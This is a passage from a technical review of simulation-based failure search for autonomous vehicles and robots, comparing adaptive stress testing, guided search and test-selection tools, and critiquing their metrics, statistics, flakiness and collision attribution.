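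Diffusion sampling had little chance to improve. Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 runs per task, at least 50 times as many as the truck study used for training. By their stopping rule, the truck search should have continued until 30% of its samples collided. Its training runs included 24 collisions, nearly all presumably among the 500 generated sequences, because the other 500 were random. The collision rate among generated sequences would then be almost 5%, so the second round of training brought no visible gain. More rounds might have produced many more collisions, or no further improvement.

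### Could the truck have avoided them?

Warner and colleagues calculated the braking needed to avoid the other vehicle in each of the nine diffusion collisions. In four, the required braking exceeded 7 metres per second squared, more than the truck's brakes can deliver. They class these four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

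Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on when the calculation is made. A vehicle closing a gap of d metres at v metres per second has to brake at v²/2d to avoid a collision. At 10 metres per second, that is 2.5 metres per second squared with 20 metres left, but 10 metres per second squared with 5 metres left. The same encounter can be avoidable at first and unavoidable a second or two later. On average, the required braking passed the limit 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds 2.24 seconds before impact. The truck might have avoided some of the four collisions by braking earlier.

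The other five may not be the planner's fault either. The planner reacted to an incorrect position for a vehicle, so the remedy could be better perception, a planner that allows for more uncertainty, or both. The team did not publish a similar breakdown for the 284 collisions from adaptive stress testing.

### Grouping the errors with principal components

An engineer can't tell what went wrong from a list of several hundred position errors, so Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis* to look for patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. The analysis finds the pattern along which the error sequences differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.

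In this invented example, each sequence has three sideways errors. Their average is (0, 1, 2) and the first component is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| Sequence | Errors in metres | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2.2, 3.6 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1.6, 2.8 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0.4, 1.2 | −1 |
| D | 0, −0.2, 0.4 | −2 |

Each sequence equals the average plus its score times the component, so the score alone can replace the three errors. A clustering method would put A and B in one group, with a mean score of 1.5, and C and D in another, with a mean of −1.5. Converting the mean scores back into errors gives a typical sequence for each group: (0, 1.9, 3.2) and (0, 0.1, 0.8).

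Warner and colleagues call such typical sequences "eigenfailures". They found three groups among the truck's collisions, but their clustering method, K-means, divides any data into as many groups as the analyst requests. The first three components explained 40% of the variance, whereas three components would explain a few per cent of the variance in 300 sequences of purely random errors. The collisions therefore share some structure, but a typical sequence leaves out much of what happened in any one of them.

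The team also concludes that errors along the road affect the outcome more than sideways errors because they varied more between collisions, but the greater variation doesn't show this. Principal components describe how the collisions differ from each other, and whatever all of them have in common goes into the average. Errors along the road may vary more because they matter less, in which case the network could output almost any value for them. They also start with a much larger standard deviation in the noise model. The team's finding that a collision requires a leftward bias suggests that sideways errors matter more, perhaps because the truck then sees the other vehicle as still outside its lane.

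The typical sequences also contain a rightward bias before the collision. The team considers this bias unnecessary and attributes it to how the network optimizes for reward, so an engineer who mistook it for a cause of the collision would look for the wrong fault.

### Replaying the errors in nearby scenarios

To test whether the failures depend on one exact situation, the team had the other vehicle cut in 5 metres closer or 5 metres farther away. They ran the trained network 100 times in each new scenario, and every run ended in a collision. The collision rate in the scenario it was trained on was 94.6%, and the difference is too large to be chance.

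The pattern doesn't depend on precise timing, although the network can adapt to the new distance because it chooses its errors as the run unfolds. Replaying a fixed typical sequence is a harder test. Warner and colleagues report that these sequences caused failures in every scenario they tried, but they don't give the number of runs. A planner that is vulnerable over a range of distances has a more serious weakness than one that fails at a single distance.

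The replays don't confirm that the three groups are separate faults, because all three sequences could be causing collisions through the leftward bias they share. The team could check this by replaying the average of all 300 sequences, or a steady leftward error of the same size. If either caused collisions just as reliably, the groups would probably be three versions of one fault. Replaying only the sideways errors, and then only the errors along the road, would show which kind the truck can't handle.

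## How the methods are tested and compared

The published results don't allow a direct ranking of these methods by the number of runs they need to find failures, because almost every team used its own controller, definition of failure and measure of success.

| System under test | Random runs that fail | Numbers per scenario | Baseline | Budget unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, Uesato and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 | 12 | Random testing | Runs to first failure | 5 instead of 1,000 |
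| Braking car on a patched road, Vardhan and Sztipanovits | 1 in 22,000 | 4 | Random testing | Runs per failure | 4 instead of 22,252 |
| Car at a T-junction, Sadeghi and colleagues | 1 in 26 | 2 | AK-MCS with a fixed safe margin | Runs until the stopping rule | 81, with the baseline unfinished after 150 rounds |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues | Not measured | Up to 600 | Tree search | Simulator steps | 0.8 million instead of 4.9 million |
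| Track-driving agent, Biagiola and Tonella | About 1 in 100 | 12 commands | Random testing | Failures in 100 scenarios | 42 instead of 1 |
| Apollo, Cheng and colleagues | About 1 in 43 | Routes, positions and speeds of other vehicles | Random mutation | Kinds of violation in 12 hours | 7.2 instead of 5.1 |
| Lidar controller on Interstate 80, O'Kelly and colleagues | 1 in 540 to 1 in 83,000 | 428 | Random testing | Precision from 100,000 runs | One guided run replaces 0.9 to 4.4 random ones, before training |
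| Two CarRacing drivers, Sinha and colleagues | 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 105,000 | 24 | Random testing | Variance for equal numbers of runs | 5 and 8 times lower |
| Autoware Mini, emergency braking, Sorokin and colleagues | Not measured | 3 | Search in the expensive simulator only | Failures in 3 hours | 247 instead of 76 |
| Planner on nuPlan recordings, Parashar and colleagues | 1 in 4 or 5 | 384 | Waymo's method | Share of 170 runs that fail | 32% instead of 27% |
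| Torc's truck planner, Warner and colleagues | None in 2,000 | Several hundred | Random testing | Share of 300 runs that collide | 95% and 3% instead of 0% |

In every row, the researchers' own method did best, on a test bed they had chosen. The rows differ in almost everything else. Failure rates range from more than 1 in 5 to about 1 in 100,000, and scenarios are described by between 2 and about 600 numbers. The rarest measured failures belong to simple controllers in simple simulators. Apollo and Autoware Mini, both complete driving systems, failed often. The failure rate of the truck's planner is unknown.

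### A large speed-up can come from the test bed

Random testing needs 1/p runs on average to find a failure, where p is the failure rate, so a guided search that needs n runs has a speed-up of

1/(p × n).

By this formula, Uesato and colleagues' search has a speed-up about 17 times larger on the humanoid than on the racing car, although it took nearly seven times as many runs on the humanoid.

Rarer failures are usually harder to find, so the humanoid's search may still be the better one. But a rare failure can also be easy to find. Suppose a controller crashes only in the fastest 1% of scenarios. A tester who always tries the highest speed first finds the fault in one run and can claim a speed-up of 100. If developers improve the controller until it crashes only in the fastest 0.001%, the same strategy still takes one run, but its speed-up is now 100,000.

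Irrelevant scenarios also inflate a method's speed-up over random testing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes two cars that approach a merge at the same constant speed. With a critical zone of 5 metres on either side of the merge point, they can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 500 metres, 96% of the runs pass even if the car under test ignores the other car. A method that only skips those runs is 25 times faster than random testing.

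A published speed-up is therefore hard to interpret without p and n. A fair comparison between two guided methods also requires the same test bed and failure threshold.

### What each yardstick rewards

*Runs to first failure* suits a team that needs only one crash to stop a release. It counts a collision even if no driver could have avoided it, and it depends heavily on luck. If every run has the same small chance of failing, the number of runs needed has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so an average over ten searches still has a standard error of about 32%. Leaving out searches that find nothing can also distort the average. If six of ten searches succeed after 100 runs on average and the other four stop after 1,000, a paper that averages only the successes reports 100 runs. The ten searches together used 4,600 runs to find six failures, or about 767 runs per failure.

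Counting *failures within a budget* gives a search credit for finding the same failure again, and which method wins can depend on the size of the budget. For example, if one method finds 10 failures an hour from the start and another trains for three hours and then finds 30 an hour, the first leads by 40 to 30 after four hours, but the second leads by 150 to 80 after eight.

Counting *distinct failures* gives a method no credit for repeats, but testers have to define when two failures are the same. Even with a good definition, a method that finds more failures tends to find more kinds. If there are ten equally common kinds, 10 random failures cover 6.5 of them on average and 50 cover almost all. Testers can remove this advantage by drawing the same number of failures from each method before counting the kinds.

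The *likelihood of the failures* matters to a team that wants to fix the failures most likely to happen on the road. It is only as accurate as the base distribution, and the usual measure, log-density, can't be interpreted on its own because it depends on the units. Measuring sensor errors in centimetres instead of metres lowers the log-density of each error by 4.6, so the log-density of a sequence of 100 errors falls by 460 even though the sequence is no less likely. Likelihoods are comparable only between methods that use the same noise model, units and run length.

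The natural measure of a method that estimates a failure rate is the error of its estimate. When the true rate is unknown, a study can report only how much the estimate varies between repeats, which doesn't reveal any group of failures that the method always misses. For example, if the true rate is 10 in a million, a method that returns 5 in a million, give or take 5%, is wrong by half. An unbiased method whose estimates vary by 30% is closer to the true rate, although it looks six times less precise.

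### Diversity and coverage can disagree

The remaining yardstick, *coverage*, is the share of known failures that a method comes close to:

C = (known failures with at least one found failure within distance r) / (all known failures).

Researchers often report *diversity* instead, because it needs no list of known failures. One common version is the average distance between the m failures that a method found:

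D = 2/(m(m − 1)) × (sum of the distances between all pairs).

The two can rank methods in opposite order. Suppose a controller has five known failures, at speeds of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres per second, and r is 2 metres per second.

| Method | Speeds of the failures found | Diversity D | Coverage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 26.7 | 40% |
| B | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 16.7 | 80% |

Method A's failures are more diverse because they lie at the two extremes, but it misses all the failures in between. A few extreme scenarios can greatly raise D, whereas C depends on r and the quality of the list.

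In Sorokin and colleagues' braking experiment, SimFusion reached the most failure clusters of the four methods but had the lowest entropy. The surrogate-assisted search had the lowest coverage, 11%, but the highest entropy, 91%. Those two scores can both be right only if entropy ignores the clusters that a method never reached, so that an even spread over very few clusters earns a high score.

Diversity can also rise while the search gets worse at finding failures. Parashar and colleagues switched off parts of their method in turn in their vehicle-detection task. Their pairwise-distance score, which they call "coverage", measures diversity in the sense used here.

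| Version | Diversity score | Runs that fail | Runs that fail severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects only unfamiliar scenarios | 0.91 | 11% | 2% |
| Full method | 0.78 | 24% | 3% |
| Selects only by predicted danger | 0.48 | 32% | 1% |

The version with the most diverse failures found the fewest. The full method ranked between the other two versions in both diversity and number of failures. It found slightly more severe failures than either, though the differences in severity are tiny.

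### Test beds with a known set of failures

Measuring coverage properly requires a reference set of true failures collected by random simulation. If one run in 100,000 fails, collecting a thousand failures takes about 100 million runs, which is 28 hours of computing if a run lasts a millisecond and 95 years if it lasts 30 seconds. The intersection and lunar-lander experiments therefore used very simple simulators to build their reference sets. A method that does well on those simulators may not do as well on full driving software.

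Sorokin and colleagues used a reference that took less computation, the pooled failures of all the methods they compared. SimFusion's 100% coverage for cut-ins therefore means it reached every cluster of failures that any of the four methods reached. A kind of failure that all four missed would not lower the score. Their clustering also required at least three similar failures to form a cluster for Autoware Mini and six for FrenetiX, so a failure found only once could not count as a separate kind.

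### Giving random testing a fair chance

Small differences in how a program detects collisions can determine which testing method performs better in a comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Haq and colleagues had found that their tool MORLOT beat random testing. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to control a vehicle in front of the car, a pedestrian and the weather, with the aim of making the car break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting anyone. TransFuser, a neural network that led the CARLA Leaderboard when Haq and colleagues tested it, drove the car.

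The original code had a setting, at first undocumented, that changed how the program detected violations. By default, the random baseline registered a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, so it missed most real collisions, in which the distance stayed slightly above zero. MORLOT's code corrected for this. Giamattei and colleagues ran the random baseline with and without the correction, with 20 four-hour searches per method on each of three routes.

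| Average violations per search | MORLOT | Random, distance only | Random, with collision sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Left turn | 16.4 | 5.5 | 15.4 |
| Right turn | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

Random testing never registered a collision with the vehicle in front under the default setting, but it registered an average of 9.2 per search on the left turn with the sensors on. MORLOT and the corrected baseline found violations of about the same number of the six requirements, with no significant difference on any route.

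MORLOT's original advantage came from the way the program counted collisions. Reinforcement learning may still be useful for testing, though. When the replication team gave it a single objective and replaced MORLOT's lookup tables with a neural network, it significantly outperformed random testing.

### Repeats, significance and effect size

Because most searches depend on random numbers, one good result may be luck. Researchers usually repeat each search and apply a *rank-sum test*, which calculates how often a ranking at least this lopsided would arise if the two methods were equally good. A result below 5% conventionally counts as significant. With three searches per method, a two-sided test gives 10% even if every search by one method beats every search by the other, so no result can be significant. Parashar and colleagues' robot comparison used only two searches per method.

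A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, so a study should also report an *effect size*. The Vargha–Delaney measure is the probability that a randomly chosen search with the first method beats a randomly chosen search with the second, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if neither method has an advantage and 1 if the first always wins.

Sorokin and colleagues report that SimFusion outperformed the best competing method in all three driving situations, and that the difference was statistically significant with a large effect size in each. They also list the number of failures found in each of the six searches per method, so readers can recalculate the significance and effect size.

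| Situation | Strongest rival | Average failures, SimFusion and rival | Effect size | Two-sided rank-sum result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Surrogate-assisted | 247 and 164 | 0.92 | 1.5% |
| Cut-in | Expensive simulator only | 177 and 129 | 0.83 | 6.5% |
| Lane change | Surrogate-assisted | 44 and 37 | 0.56 | About 80% |

The evidence supports the braking result. The cut-in result is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that SimFusion can't be worse. The lane-change figures don't support the claim. Three of the surrogate-assisted searches found 47 to 56 failures, at least as many as the best SimFusion searches, while the other three found far fewer. SimFusion was more consistent on lane changes, which is an advantage but not the one claimed.

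### Counting every run

Parashar and colleagues calculate the total cost of a search as

C = N_t c_t + N_p c_p + training,

where N_t and N_p are the numbers of expensive and cheap runs, and c_t and c_p are the costs of one run of each kind. This makes it possible to compare tasks with very different simulators. A cheap test took about 2 seconds for their walking robot, which allowed 2,000 of them, but about 83 seconds for a robot arm, which allowed only 110.

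The formula leaves out the runs used to choose a method's settings, which can outnumber all the others, as they did for adaptive stress testing on the truck. A fair comparison would count these runs and allow the baseline a similar number for tuning. If a team tries 15 configurations of its own method and only one of its rival's, the results partly reflect the difference in tuning.

If a team can reuse its training data, T training runs that save s runs per search pay for themselves after T/s searches.

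### Tool competitions

Competitions avoid some of these problems because the organisers, not the inventors, choose the test bed and run the tools. The 2021 and 2022 competitions at the SBST software-testing workshop produced several generators that evolve road shapes to make a simulated car fail. Frenetic applies a genetic algorithm to the road's curvature, and its successor FreneticV produces fewer roads that cross themselves. AmbieGen uses the genetic algorithm NSGA-II with two objectives.

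The 2025 competition used tests from these three generators for a different task. Tools had to select failing tests from an existing set (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025, *ICST Tool Competition 2025*). The organisers had 32,580 completed tests in 36 suites. For each suite, a tool received 80% of the tests as training data and chose from the remaining 20%. The baseline picked each test with a probability of one half. The number of failures in the table is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it.

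| Tool | Tests selected per suite | Share that fail | Failures found | Simulation time per failure, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selector | 88 | 38% | 33 | 1.00 |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 32 | 0.80 |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 25 | 0.83 |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 39 | 0.74 |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 10 | 0.47 |
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 55 | 0.42 |

ITS4SDC ranked first on both of the organisers' measures of cost-effectiveness, which were the share of selected tests that fail and the simulation time per failure. DRVN Tool came second on both, although it found fewer failures than any other tool, including the random selector. Neither measure penalises a tool for missing failures.

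The competition can't show whether any of these tools would find a rare failure, because 38% of randomly chosen tests fail. At that rate, a tool can raise the share of failures by a factor of 2.6 at most, and ITS4SDC achieved 2.1. Random selection would have needed about 145 tests to find 55 failures, so ITS4SDC saved about 77 runs per suite, but the results don't count any runs used to train it. It took about 0.3 seconds to initialise, only slightly longer than the random selector, which suggests that it was already trained. If its training needed as many completed tests as the organisers supplied for one suite, about 724, it would have to be reused on nearly ten suites to save as many runs as its training used.

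Birchler and colleagues found no clear difference in diversity between the tools, but they measured diversity by the average curvature of the selected roads, so fifty copies of one sharply curved road would score higher than fifty different roads with gentler bends.

### Simulators that change their verdict

All these measures rely on a failing scenario failing again when it is rerun. Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes of flakiness in a simulated mobile robot, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, delays in messages between programs, and variation in how long the neural-network controller takes to respond. Fixing the random seed does not remove any of these causes.

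Estimates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons including bugs and the rendering engine. Sorokin and colleagues, who also used CARLA, saw no substantial flakiness in preliminary experiments.

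Even when a simulator rarely reports false failures, they can outnumber the real ones. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1 of every 1,000 safe runs, and the controller really fails in 1 of every 100,000 runs, 100,000 random runs will produce about 100 false failures and one real one. Running each failing scenario again removes most of the false ones.

However, a second run that passes doesn't prove that the first failure was false. A controller that crashes in 30% of runs of the same scenario has a serious fault, but Biagiola and Tonella's majority rule for ten runs would discard that fault 95% of the time. It is better to report the share of runs that fail and to find out whether the variation comes from the simulator or the driving software.

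The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* notes that researchers have proposed few alternatives. Discarding them is risky because many searches look for scenarios close to the border between passing and failing, and these are especially likely to pass on one run and fail on another. One alternative trains a classifier to recognise flaky tests from a few runs. Another runs the tests in two simulators and prioritises those with the same outcome in both, on the assumption that they are more reliable.

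### Collisions that a competent driver could have avoided

A search that controls the other road users can produce any number of collisions by making them drive recklessly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects figures from several studies that examined who was responsible for the collisions.

| How the scenarios arose | Accidents examined | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
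| Other vehicles start at random and keep a constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz, another test generator | 31 | 32% |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning controls the other vehicles | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

The studies didn't all judge responsibility the same way, so the percentages can't be used to rank the tools. But a method that found twice as many collisions as another may still have found fewer faults if most of its collisions belong in the last column.

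For simple conflicts, a tester can calculate whether the car had a safe option. Suppose the car approaches a junction where another vehicle has priority, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond. The car can either stop before the junction or accelerate through it and stop behind the stationary vehicle. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 5, and the vehicle with priority travels at 15 metres per second.

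| Car's speed and distance from the junction | Distance needed to stop | To go first, the other vehicle must be at least | And the free road beyond must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, 10 m away | 2.5 m | 23 m away | 6.5 m |
| 10 m/s, 8 m away | 10 m | 11 m away | 13 m |

In the first situation, the car can always stop, so it is at fault in any collision with the vehicle that has priority. In the second, it can't stop in time. If only 5 metres of road are free beyond the junction, it has no safe option, and the test doesn't measure how well the software drives.

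A strict rule of this kind can excuse too many failures. Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated car should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and that failing to do so is a fault in the car. They add that nobody has a method for completely defining the conditions a car must handle, so it remains unclear how to distinguish a fault from an impossible test. Two teams can therefore count different numbers of failures in the same set of collisions.

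### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

A driving system that passes a difficult test can still fail an easier version of it, contrary to what testers often assume. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* tested eight openly available systems, moving the other vehicles farther away after each success. Five of the eight sometimes failed the easier test, in up to 7.3% of the tests of one kind of manoeuvre. The five included all four systems that rely on a single neural network. For these systems, a search that concentrates on the most difficult scenarios can miss failures in ordinary ones, and a metric that counts only failures in difficult scenarios won't reveal the omission.

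The systems also behaved differently in the same situation depending on how they had reached it. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second if the test began at that speed than if it had just slowed down from 30. In another test, CARLA's built-in autopilot crossed a junction safely ahead of another vehicle. When the researchers started a new test with the car at a position and speed it had reached partway through the first, it accelerated less and the two vehicles collided. To reproduce a failure from the middle of a run, testers therefore have to restore the driving software's internal state as well as the vehicles' positions and speeds.
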